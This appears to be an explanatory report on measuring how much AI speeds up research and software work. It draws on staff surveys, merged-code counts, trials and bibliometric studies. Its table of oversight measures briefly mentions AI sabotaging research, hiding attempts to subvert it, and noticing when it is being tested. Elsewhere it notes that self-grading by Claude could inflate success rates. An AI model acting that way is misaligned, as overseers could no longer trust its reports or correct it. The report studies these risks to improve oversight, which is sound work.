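"Significant" has two meanings here. A statistically significant trial result is one that chance alone would rarely produce. To meet Anthropic's threshold for known weapons (CB-1), a model must "significantly help" people with basic training, which is a judgement about how large and important the help is. A small trial can easily miss a dangerous effect, and even a small effect can be statistically significant if the trial is huge.

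Anthropic has no single test for whether a model passes this threshold, and it was not fully confident that Mythos 5 did. Since it hadn't been able to rule out the capability in several weaker models, it would have needed compelling evidence to classify Mythos 5 differently. This is a sensible way to handle uncertainty when missing a danger could be catastrophic, but the resulting classification does not show that novices can now make weapons.

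Anthropic placed Mythos 5 below the threshold for new weapons (CB-2) mainly because the model had few original ideas and poor strategic judgement. Anthropic also gave less weight to impressive results from short exercises, because AI tends to do worse in real work than in tests. It reached the same conclusions about the later Mythos 5.1, with some uncertainty about new weapons.

Outsiders graded some of the work and took part in the red teams, but Anthropic chose the exercises and made the final decision. The outside group MCNAIR reviewed the decision on Mythos 5.1 and pointed out that it rests mostly on the model's failures in exercises with people. Such failures are hard for outsiders to check, whereas anyone with access can repeat an automated test. They may also depend on how skilfully the participants used the model.

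Specialists can also misjudge how much a model helps them, as the developers in METR's first trial did. A biologist who says a model helped her substantially may be right, but estimating how well she would have done without it requires a comparison group.

### Old models, short training and the wrong users

One objection to Active Site's trial is that its models are out of date. Participants got GPT-5 only about two weeks before the trial ended. Mythos 5, working without a human, scored 56% on the virology test where novices in Zhang and colleagues' study scored 27.7% with mid-2025 models. As of mid-November 2026, nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices or specialists using models released in 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes an even newer model whose biological capabilities are advanced enough that people could misuse them to create weapons.

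Higher test scores are a reason to repeat the trial, but we can't tell from them what the result would be. In early 2025, o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialities, yet the novices who used it that summer still mostly failed. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using past trials to work out how test scores translate into uplift, then predicting the uplift from each new model's scores. Only one large laboratory trial has been run, so there is too little data to do this for physical work.

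The trial's author at METR would like a trial to be run at least every six months. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, but most of the cost is fixed, so testing another model at the same time is cheap. Developers would still release models before the results came in. If a later trial showed a danger, they could tighten the safeguards on a model they run themselves but not take back one that people had already downloaded.

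Another objection is that four hours of training was too little. In the group with models, 40% never uploaded a picture, although a model might have spotted a problem in a photograph of their cells. The researchers found no clear sign that heavier users did better at growing cells. This is weak evidence that training wouldn't help, because people may have turned to the models more when they were stuck, and heavy users didn't necessarily use them well. The researchers accept that more proficient novices might have achieved more.

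The rules also made the trial harder than a real attempt in some ways and easier in others. A real attacker could work longer hours, study at home, and ask questions on forums under a false pretext. But she would have to find her own laboratory and materials, which Active Site provided. Active Site also simplified some tasks and let people do them separately instead of as one continuous project. METR's author thinks nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate AI's effect in the real world.

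Perhaps the most serious criticism is that novices are the wrong people to study. People with some training in biology can ask better questions and catch more of a model's mistakes, so AI may become dangerously helpful to them first. A trial of novices would then give a late warning. The case for studying novices is that there are far more of them, so even a small chance of success for each could matter. Both groups can be worth studying, and METR's author agrees that Active Site tested only one of several possible threats.

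Trials with specialists would be harder to run. Fewer are available to recruit, success is difficult to define when the task is to invent something new, and the work needs closer supervision. Specialists also differ so much in experience that two small groups might be unequal from the start. One remedy is to give each specialist two similar tasks, choose at random which one she does with AI, and compare the two results. METR's trials used a similar design with software developers, who became reluctant to work without AI, and biologists may become just as reluctant.

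## What AI laboratories' staff report and their records show

AI companies can survey staff or examine work records without asking anyone to give up AI, so both methods are much easier than a trial. Staff at Anthropic have estimated AI's effect on their work several times in 2026. The typical estimate rose from a factor of 2 in February to a factor of about 12 in October.

| When | Model | Who answered | What they estimated | Typical answer |
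|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 technical staff | Gain in productivity | 2 times (median) |
| March | Claude Mythos Preview | 130 staff from research teams | Output compared with having no AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway | 4 times (median) |
| October | An unreleased internal model | Staff in informal polls on Slack, the company's chat system | Productivity compared with having no AI | About 12 times (average) |

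The Memo's *Special edition* (2026) quotes a mean gain of 152%, or about 2.5 times, for February. The mean is above the median because some people gave very high answers. Anthropic expected the true uplift in March to be somewhat lower than its staff's estimate of 4 times, but thought it plausible that many of them were doing their core work several times faster. The Indian Express reports that the October figure was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

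The models improved between February and October, but the answers don't show that the models' effect grew sixfold, because Anthropic surveyed different groups each time. It deliberately included infrastructure staff in February and polled research teams in March. The October figure came from people using the company's most capable internal model, who may be more enthusiastic about AI than their colleagues.

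The answers also depend on how the question is worded. The researcher who used AI to make extra charts could truthfully say that her week's work would have taken 5 times as long without AI, though it was only 1.4 times as valuable as before. METR suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys have tended to give the first kind of figure. The March wording should have discouraged this, if people read the question carefully and answered it as written.

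METR saw the October polls during its outside assessment of Anthropic and treated them as very weak evidence. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), it did so because staff had put little effort into their answers and because individual gains are not the same as an acceleration of the whole company. Infobae describes the 12-fold figure as a maximum increase in working speed, whereas The Indian Express describes it as an average gain in productivity.

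The October figure is possible. By Greenblatt's formulas, a researcher uplift of 12 with no extra computing power would make algorithmic research about 3.9 times as fast. Overall AI progress would be only about 3 times as fast, because he attributes a third of it to larger training runs. METR's central estimate for Anthropic was about twice as fast. Cotra's estimate of an uplift of about 10 is closer to the polls, but she derived it from the acceleration, so it does little to confirm them.

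### METR's review of the February survey

Anthropic used the February survey mainly to judge whether Opus 4.6 could replace junior researchers, and secondarily to measure productivity. The model had done so well on most of the company's automated tests of research ability that the tests could no longer rule out such replacement. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on the survey to support its claim that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low.

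Anthropic reported that none of the 16 participants thought it more likely than not that the model could be a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. They said that the model couldn't manage a week-long, ambiguous task by itself and lacked the knowledge of the organisation needed to set priorities.

Anthropic showed METR the survey questions and described its follow-up conversations with participants. METR concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk.

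One of their main objections was that the lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 1% would have had to choose the same answer as someone who put it at 45%. A 45% chance that AI could soon replace junior researchers would hardly support a claim of very low risk.

Five of the 16 had initially chosen a higher answer. Anthropic messaged them directly and reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, but pointed out that following up only the worrying answers could bias the results. One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. METR considered it a significant problem that Anthropic had counted this person as a no, and expected the company to correct its report.

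The survey's wording may also have encouraged reassuring answers. Its title included ASL-4, Anthropic's name for a stricter level of safety precautions, and staff read in the introduction that their answers would help decide whether that level applied. The crucial question appeared under a table heading about capabilities that "we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

METR rated the small sample as a minor problem, but a sample of 16 people can easily miss a minority view. If one in ten of Anthropic's researchers thought the model could soon replace a junior colleague, a random sample that size would include none of them about 19% of the time.

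METR also doubted that staff could answer accurately, because developers in its first trial had badly misjudged their own speed. It especially doubted that staff could predict what a model they had only just started using could do with better tools. The survey's framing may have led staff to understate what the model could do, while people's usual optimism about their own speed may have inflated the productivity estimates.

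METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, based on its own tests and because no credible reports had emerged, after months of public use, that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. But it rejected Anthropic's assumption that ruling out full automation was enough. If AI did all the engineering, ran every experiment and analysed the results, progress could speed up enormously even if people still chose the direction.

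The reviewers proposed several repairs:

- let staff give any percentage, or at least add an option such as "very unlikely (<1%)";
- survey more people, and report how long they had used the model and in what form;
- use neutral wording;
- publish other evidence too, such as spending on research and how quickly algorithms are becoming more efficient.

Anthropic had the power to veto the publication of METR's review, though it let METR publish without redactions.

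### METR's own survey

METR surveyed 349 technical workers, using three measures of how much AI increased the value of their work and one of how much it increased their speed. The median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times for value and 3 times for speed. METR expected the speed figure to be higher because of Cadillac tasks.

One of the value questions was how many months people would have needed, without AI, to produce work as valuable as last month's. Another was how many copies of themselves, without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. METR expected higher answers to this question, since people working in parallel have to coordinate, but it didn't clearly find this. The third question was what fraction of last month's value people would have produced without AI. Someone who answered two months to the first question should answer a half to the third, but the answers to these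 two questions differed noticeably. A typical figure from such a survey therefore depends partly on which of several reasonable questions the researchers choose.

METR asked the same question about three years. The median respondent recalled a gain of 1.3 times for March 2025, reported 2 times for March 2026 and predicted 2.5 times for March 2027. The recalled figure is close to the 1.25 times that developers in METR's first trial estimated for themselves in early 2025, when AI was actually slowing them down. Most respondents weren't those developers and did different work, so the similarity doesn't prove them wrong, but it makes their estimate for 2026 harder to trust.

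Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and those with strong views about AI may have been more likely to reply. METR paid about 70% of participants, an average of $200 each. METR's own employees gave lower estimates of value than any other group it examined. METR thought this was most likely because the employees knew about the gap between perceived and measured speed in its first trial, though they may have overcorrected or had work that suits AI less well.

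METR also examined the claims of the seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could see the public work of two, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Two others credited AI agents with abilities that METR found hard to believe. A fifth seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR thought the gain was more in quantity or speed than in value. It knew too little about the remaining two to judge.

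As a further check, METR asked what people would give up to keep their AI tools. The median respondent would have given up 29% of a month's salary to keep them for that month, which suggests respondents found the tools useful. But METR had to use Claude to estimate salaries, some people offered more than their whole estimated pay, and the employer gets most of the benefit of faster work.

METR advises AI companies to ask about value, and to ask managers or staff who study productivity instead of relying on workers' assessments of themselves. It also suggests taking AI tools away from some respondents for a month, so that the question about giving up AI is not just hypothetical. That would bring back much of the difficulty of running a trial.

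### Counting merged code

Anthropic's best-known work record is the amount of code that each contributor merges, or adds to the shared codebase, per day. This was roughly constant from 2021 to 2024. According to Kwa, it rose to 2.5 times that level by the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the merged code in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025.

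These figures don't depend on people's estimates of their own speed, but the amount of code can increase more than the amount of useful work.

In METR's first trial, code written with AI was an estimated 1.83 times as long, but the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.22 to 2.57. If the same range applied at Anthropic, the eightfold rise would mean the code does between 3.1 and 6.6 times as much. But the models in that trial date from early 2025, and newer ones may be more or less wordy.

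Kwa doubts that wordiness explains most of the growth in 2026. AI was probably already writing most of the code when output was 2.5 times its old level, and he has the impression that newer models are not much wordier. If so, the later rise from 2.5 to 8 times must mostly have another cause. But he admits that engineers who no longer have time to read their code may let it become bloated.

**Code of little use.** Some of the new code would never have been worth writing by hand. Kwa suggests a way to estimate its minimum value. If AI writes a minor tool 25 times as fast as a person could, an engineer who uses her time sensibly will build it only if it is worth at least 4% as much as other code that would take the same time to write by hand. Most people at METR get less than a 25-fold speed-up on such code, so its value should be above that minimum, unless they are writing it for fun.

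Other work that people would not have done by hand is clearly useful. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one type of error a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic gives the fixes as an example of work that would not have happened without AI, so the four-year estimate is a poor measure of their value, but the fall in errors suggests that they mattered.

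Anthropic divides the total lines of code merged by the number of active contributors, meaning everyone who has merged code in the past twelve months, so the average depends on who contributes. Suppose 100 engineers used to merge 100 lines a day each and now merge 800. Then 100 salespeople start using Claude to write small tools and merge 50 lines a day each. The total goes up, but the average falls from 800 to 425 lines, so the measured rise is 4.25-fold instead of eightfold. The average would go up if occasional contributors stopped merging code. Kwa thinks this is unlikely to explain much of the rise.

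A count of lines also doesn't measure the code's quality. Anthropic says many of its staff think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and is now about equal, though not all agree. The company has also added an automated reviewer. After testing it on past code changes, the company estimated that reviewing every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of its Claude website. As the volume of code grows, people may be unable to check it as fast as Claude writes it. The amount of merged code could then stop growing even if Claude kept getting faster, or it could keep growing because people checked the code less carefully.

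### Estimating how long the work would have taken

Some researchers ask language models to estimate how long a person would have needed to do the work, instead of counting lines of code. Epoch AI did this for 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It counted the days on which a contributor finished work that would have taken an experienced engineer more than 24 hours without AI. These made up 8% of contributor-days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier.

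Nobody could do that much work by hand in a day, so if the estimates are right, AI must have helped on those days. But the 8% describes only the most productive days, and Epoch AI treats the estimates as an upper bound on the time saved. Without AI, the engineers would have built less or built it differently.

METR used a similar method on records of its own staff's work with Claude Code in January 2026 and estimated that AI had made the recorded tasks 1.5 to 13 times as fast, depending on the person. METR describes these figures as a "soft upper bound" and suggests that running several agents at once may partly explain some people's high figures.

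### How much of the research AI leads

Lines of code and hours saved don't show who makes the decisions. In September 2026, Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, which sorts its AI research and development by how much of the work Claude does. At level AL4, Claude "leads" the work under human supervision. Anthropic reported that under 1% of its work was at this level in February and 26% in August.

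Anthropic acknowledged that it used its own models to make these ratings. A model might be too quick to judge that Claude led a project when it only assisted. The low February figure is some reassurance, because if the same model rated both months by the same rules and wrongly credited Claude with leading a large share of ordinary work, that figure would have been higher. But there may have been many more borderline cases by August. Anthropic could test for this by having people rate a random sample of projects from both months without knowing which month each came from.

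The index can't easily be converted into a speed-up. If Claude took over 26% of researchers' previous work and needed none of their time for it, they would get through that workload at most 1.35 times as fast. The true gain could be larger because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller because supervision takes time and some of the work Claude leads may be work that nobody would have done before.

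That September, OpenAI also announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the research priorities. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI hopes to build a more independent AI researcher by March 2028.

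Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that over half of the agents' successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still needed human intervention. This is compatible with OpenAI's claim, since OpenAI's definition of an intern allows for human direction. But the figure covers only successful tasks, so it understates how often the agents failed to complete a task by themselves. For example, if the agents succeeded at 60% of tasks and needed help with half of those, they would have completed only 30% by themselves.

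In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam read OpenAI's results as showing that the reliability of its agents on real research tasks was flat. Anthropic, by contrast, reported that Claude's success rate on its staff's most open-ended coding problems had risen by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. A session counted as a success if Claude clearly completed the user's task without needing correction.

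The two companies may have had different results, or their measurements may not be comparable. Claude also judged which of Anthropic's sessions had succeeded, so generous marking could have inflated the success rate, and some of the rise could have come from a change in how it marked. Either company's records could also hide progress, because staff give agents harder problems as the agents improve, which can keep the success rate flat. Sorting tasks by length or difficulty reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because two eight-hour tasks can differ greatly in how much judgement they need.

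### Research projects with and without a score

Agents get their best results in research where they can measure their own progress. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude agents the open AI safety problem of how to get a weaker model to supervise a stronger one reliably. It scored solutions by how much they closed the gap between the weaker model's own performance and the stronger model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, while the agents closed 97%, using around $18,000 of computing power.

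The agents designed all their own experiments, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The agents worked for a combined 800 hours, about ten times what two people work in an ordinary week. Their solution did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested agents on less clearly defined research. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

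Two projects are too few to estimate how often agents fail at open-ended research. The judges may also have been stricter than other reviewers, because they knew the questions unusually well and had their own answers to compare with the agents' work. Still, measuring engineering by code written or experiments run could be misleading, since the agents did a great deal of such work on both projects without producing an acceptable result.

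Anthropic has tried to measure research judgement more directly. It found 129 moments in real sessions where a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. It showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, compared Claude's suggestion with what the researcher had done. It rated Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion as better than the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

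Anthropic chose moments when people had gone wrong, so the 64% figure doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than its researchers. A fair comparison would also include moments when the researcher chose well and Claude might have suggested something worse. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative because both models were tested on the same moments, though both figures rely on Claude as the judge.

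### What companies could measure instead

Chan and colleagues proposed 14 measures that AI companies, governments and outside researchers could track. Some concern the amount of automation or the pace of progress, and others *oversight*, which they define as understanding the research process and keeping informed control over it. They rated how feasible each measure would be and listed ways it could mislead.

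| Measure | Feasibility | One way it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| AI's scores on tests of AI research | High | Real projects are longer and less clearly defined |
| Trials comparing people, AI, and both together | Moderate | Participants' skills differ between trials |
| Tests of whether staff would catch sabotage by AI | Low to moderate | AI may not attempt sabotage unless told to |
| Tests for dangerous tendencies in AI | High | Models may notice that they are in a test |
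| Yearly fall in the computing power needed for a given result | Moderate to high | The cause may not be AI |
| Staff surveys on productivity | High | Staff may forget tasks that AI has taken over |
| Surveys on AI's part in major decisions | Low to moderate | Staff may understate AI's role |
| How researchers spend their time | Moderate | Time spent is not the same as useful output |
| Faults in AI's work, and who reviewed it | Low to moderate | Checks may miss faults typical of AI |
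| Real attempts by AI to subvert research | Low to moderate | AI may hide its attempts |
| Number and performance of researchers | Moderate to high | Hiring also depends on funding |
| How the company uses its computing power | Moderate to high | More efficient methods change the amounts needed |
| Computing power's share of research spending | High | Larger training runs also raise it |
| What AI may do without human approval | Moderate to high | Staff may not follow the written rules |

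Chan and colleagues recommend using the measures in combination. Suppose a company spends $600 million on computing power for research and $400 million on staff, and a few years later spends $1.8 billion and $450 million. Computing power's share of the budget has risen from 60% to 80%. This could be because AI is replacing researchers, or because the company used nearly all the extra computing power to train larger models, in which case it may have automated very little. Records of how the company used its computing power would help to distinguish these explanations.

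Even several measures together could miss an important change. If AI does everything except choose the research direction, that one human task may slow progress. The measures would then show extensive automation but little acceleration. Automating the last task could speed up progress dramatically while barely changing the figures.

Surveys could be more useful for comparing teams than for estimating the size of a speed-up. If staff working on AI's capabilities report a fourfold speed-up and safety staff report a twofold one, both figures may be too high. But if both groups exaggerate by the same factor, the capabilities staff's speed-up is still twice as large. That ratio is relevant to the worry that safeguards will fall behind. The comparison would be wrong if one group exaggerated more than the other, perhaps because its members use AI more often or believe in it more strongly.

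Companies would have to collect most of this information themselves, and they may have reasons to distort it. Chan and colleagues note that a company might understate automation for fear of government intervention. A company that wants to impress investors or recruits might instead overstate it. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies hire outside organisations to run surveys by a standard method, and that governments collect the most sensitive figures in confidence and perhaps publish only industry-wide totals.

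## Output in software firms and in science outside the laboratories

AI companies' records mostly stop when code is merged into the codebase or an agent finishes a task. Researchers outside those companies have also tracked whether colleagues check the work, whether it reaches the public and whether anyone uses it. AI's effect tends to shrink from each stage to the next.

The studies in question observed people who chose for themselves whether to use AI, so they all have to deal with selection effects.

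### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by the number of *pull requests* merged per engineer per month. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues normally review before merging. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers. The average active developer submitted 21.2 a month in early 2025 and 44.3 a month by April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

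Some of that increase might have happened without AI. To estimate how much, He and colleagues used a method called *difference-in-differences*, which compares the change among adopters with the change among colleagues over the same months. If adopters go from 20 pull requests a month to 30, while colleagues without AI go from 20 to 24, the estimated effect is 1.5 divided by 1.2, or 1.25. In its simplest form, the equation is

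$$\log y_{it} = \alpha_i + \lambda_t + \beta A_{it} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

where $y_{it}$ is the number of pull requests from developer $i$ in month $t$, and $A_{it}$ is 1 if she used AI that month and 0 if not. The term $\alpha_i$ absorbs lasting differences between developers, such as talent, and $\lambda_t$ absorbs anything that affects everyone in a given month, such as a holiday or pressure from management. Able developers therefore can't inflate $\beta$ just by being likelier to adopt AI. A developer who started using AI in the same month that she decided to work harder still could.

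The answer depends a good deal on the comparison.

| Comparison | Pull requests, as a multiple |
|---|---|
| Raw increase per active developer | 2.09 |
| Same developer before and after, at April 2026 levels of AI use | 1.72 |
| The same, allowing for whatever affected everyone each month | 1.46 |
| Average over all months of AI use, with the same allowance | 1.22 |
| Average, compared only with colleagues who had not yet adopted AI | 1.14 or 1.18 |

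He and colleagues prefer 1.46. The averages are lower partly because they include people's first months with AI, when the gains were smaller. Neither figure in the last row is clearly distinguishable from no effect at the usual 95% level. He and colleagues argue that those two methods wrongly attribute the rapid growth of early 2026 to general change over time instead of to AI. That is plausible, though it means the size of the effect is much less certain than its direction.

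They also call their results an "upper envelope" rather than a typical figure for the industry. The company was young and enthusiastic about AI, didn't cap spending on AI tools, and had a lot of recent code. Adopting AI raised a developer's pull requests by 44% in code projects begun since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though chance could explain the smaller gain. This fits METR's first trial, where AI slowed developers down on large, mature projects. Spending on Claude Code, the company's main AI tool, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold.

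When a company announces a target, staff may find ways to hit it without doing more work, such as splitting one change into several. He and colleagues found little sign of this. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. AI's wordiness could explain all of that growth, since METR roughly estimates that code written with AI takes 1.83 times as many lines, which would turn 35 into 64. So the typical pull request may do no more than it used to, but it probably doesn't do much less. Longer hours explained at most a fifth of the gain.

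### Who checks the extra code

The company's developers produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as before, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them. The table applies He and colleagues' percentages to every 100 pull requests the company used to handle.

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A human reviewer wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| A human reviewed it without commenting | 50 | 146 |
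| No human reviewed it | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People commented on more pull requests than before, but the number that no human reviewed rose about ninefold. Automated reviewers took on much of the work, and the share of pull requests they examined rose from about 19% to 84%.

The company didn't see a sudden drop in quality. Developers were no more likely to undo a change after merging it, and in the two weeks after merging AI-written code, they were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. These tests are weak because they miss unnoticed faults and code that will be hard to maintain. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests, and He and colleagues could not tell whether the extra fixes were for old faults or new ones.

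Evidence from public software projects is mixed. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that developers closed most pull requests made by a person working with AI without explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public AI projects from 224 organisations, where people reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no detectable AI use. The review rate for pull requests with detectable AI use was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but weighting the figures by contributor removed this gap. That suggests a few prolific users of AI, whose work gets little review, may account for the difference.

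### From code to software that people use

A merged pull request is not yet a finished product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracked the output of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code, from the lines they wrote to the versions they released.

Demirer and colleagues paired each adopter with a developer who had been active on the same date one year earlier, because many developers from the same year were probably using AI without leaving any public trace. Developers also tend to try new tools when they are busy, which could make any tool look effective. To check for this, the researchers ran the same analysis on two tools without AI. One had no lasting effect and the other raised activity by 23%, compared with 109% for AI agents that work alongside the developer. Busy periods therefore probably explain only a small part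 of the AI result.

The table shows the increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A *commit* is a set of changes that a developer saves together, and a *release* is a version packaged for others to use.

| Increase in | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside the developer | Agents working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% |
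| Projects contributed to | 14% | 26% | 14% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | not reported |

The paper's headline figures, about 180% more commits and 30% more releases, are the sums of these rows. No single group of developers showed both increases. The commit figure includes agents that work alone, but the release figure excludes them because they can't publish a release. Without those agents, the increase in commits is about 145%, compared with 30% for releases.

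The figures for releases also come from fewer people, since Demirer and colleagues had to exclude anyone who had made no release in the weeks before adopting AI. This left only 2,800 of the more than 17,000 people who adopted Claude Code. If these were unusually active developers, AI may have raised their commits by less than average too. Among all users of the agents that work alongside people, commits rose by 217% for the least active quarter and 62% for the most active. But Demirer and colleagues found that AI's effect shrank by similar amounts from one stage to the next at different levels of activity, so the exclusions probably don't explain most of the gap.

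They attribute the losses to work people still have to do at each stage, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. Their model fits the autocomplete results best with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means extra code is a poor substitute for this human work. Results for agents that work alongside the developer exceeded the model's predictions for both commits and pull requests. Results for agents that work alone roughly matched the prediction for commits but far exceeded the one for pull requests, presumably because these agents open pull requests themselves.

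The studies differ on whether gains grow over time because of practice or better models. At He's company, developers gained more the more they had used AI, but better models arrived in the same months, so the two effects couldn't be separated. Demirer and colleagues found that gains among people who adopted Claude Code in its first three weeks held roughly steady for months, then rose sharply when Claude Opus 4.5 came out. Early users of autocomplete, which kept the same underlying model, showed no such rise. This points to better models more than to practice.

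Demirer and colleagues also counted new apps. Apple's App Store received 30,000 to 50,000 a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000, and the number of new apps in Google's app store rose after a long decline. But the total use of each month's new apps in their first three months, measured by downloads or ratings, did not rise in any of these stores.

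On Apple's store, the share of new apps with fewer than 10 ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the extra apps aren't giving users better matches for their tastes, but that conclusion is too strong. If the number of new apps doubled from 40,000 to 80,000 while the share reaching 10 ratings fell from 21% to 14%, the number reaching 10 ratings would still rise from 8,400 to 11,200. More people could be finding a niche app that suits them, even though the typical new app does worse. People may also take longer than three months to discover a good app, and downloads don't measure software that companies build for internal use.

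### More papers, but how much more knowledge?

Scientists who adopt language models also produce more. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined 2.1 million preprints, papers posted online before peer review, from January 2018 to June 2024. To detect AI-written text, they trained a model on abstracts from before 2023 and GPT-3.5 rewrites of them. They counted an author as an adopter from the first paper that showed signs of AI. They then compared the change in adopters' output with that of similar authors whose papers showed no such signs.

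Output by researchers who adopted AI rose by 36% in an archive covering mainly physics, mathematics and computer science, 53% in one for biology, and 60% in one for the social sciences, law and humanities. Authors with Asian names at Asian institutions gained the most, between 43% and 89%, compared with 24% to 46% for authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries. This pattern is consistent with AI mainly saving people the effort of writing in a second language.

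The method counts an author as an adopter only once she has posted a paper that triggers the detector, so authors who post more papers have more chances to be counted. The software studies mostly avoid this problem. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), which covers 1.1 million papers, found more signs of AI among first authors who post preprints more often. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge that the timing of adoption may depend on productivity and don't claim to have shown cause and effect.

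The researchers used later publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference as a rough measure of quality. Papers with more complex prose were more likely to be published if they showed no signs of AI use, but less likely if they did. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference showed the same pattern. Editors can therefore no longer rely on polished writing as a quick sign of careful research, at a time when submissions are increasing.

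The comparison is between simpler and more complex papers within each group, so it doesn't show that AI-assisted papers are worse on average. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) argues from 69,209 health informatics articles that AI-assisted writing isn't simply a mark of less serious scholarship, but accepts that its results "do not prove better science".

In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) studied 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. Most of the AI they studied was older machine learning for analysing data rather than chatbots. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received 4.84 times as many citations. These gaps may partly reflect other differences between the two groups, such as funding or ambition.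 The advantage remained when Hao and colleagues compared scientists who had started their careers in similar positions, but the researchers say they can't fully establish that AI caused it.

Hao and colleagues also measured how wide a range of topics the papers covered. They used a language model to place each paper at a point in a mathematical space, with similar papers close together, and compared the spread of samples of papers with and without AI. The AI papers covered a 4.63% narrower range and were concentrated in areas where data were plentiful. Papers citing the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another, which suggests that many people were working on the same popular problem without building on each other's results.

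AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total, and a narrower set of papers can still add to what everyone knows, so the 4.63% figure does not show that science as a whole is shrinking. The figure is also compatible with another finding by Kusumegi and colleagues, that authors who adopt language models cite more books and newer, less famous work, because a scientist can read more widely while studying a more crowded subject.

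None of these studies measured knowledge directly. Papers, citations and acceptance by a journal are all imperfect substitutes, and AI can raise the number of papers without affecting how much anyone learns. There is fairly good evidence that scientists who use AI write more papers, but it is still unclear whether they discover more.

### The materials study that MIT disowned

In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), posted *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, which for a few months seemed to have answered that question. It described 1,018 scientists at a large American company that had supposedly given its teams, in random order, an AI tool for inventing materials. According to the paper, scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced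 17% more product prototypes.

The paper seemed to provide evidence that other studies lacked, because it combined randomisation with real research and followed the gains from discovery to product. Leading economists praised it, and newspapers reported it widely. In May 2025, after an internal review, MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data or in the truth of the research, and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. It didn't publish the details of the review, citing student privacy. The paper's figures should carry no weight, even as a rough guide.

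Outsiders could not have checked data from an unnamed company, and the results matched what many people already expected. Sound research can also depend on data that outsiders can't check. Although He and colleagues have published their analysis code and the company they studied took no part in the analysis, they can't share the company's data. Demirer and colleagues rely partly on confidential records from Microsoft. There is no sign of anything wrong with either study, but it would be unwise to base a policy on either until someone finds similar results with other data.

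### Where faster work gets held up

Peer review can come under the same strain as code review. If all authors wrote 50% more papers and reviewers spent no more time reviewing, each paper would get a third less of their time. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors who can no longer judge papers by their writing will rely more on authors' reputations and institutions, which would hurt the newcomers AI had helped.

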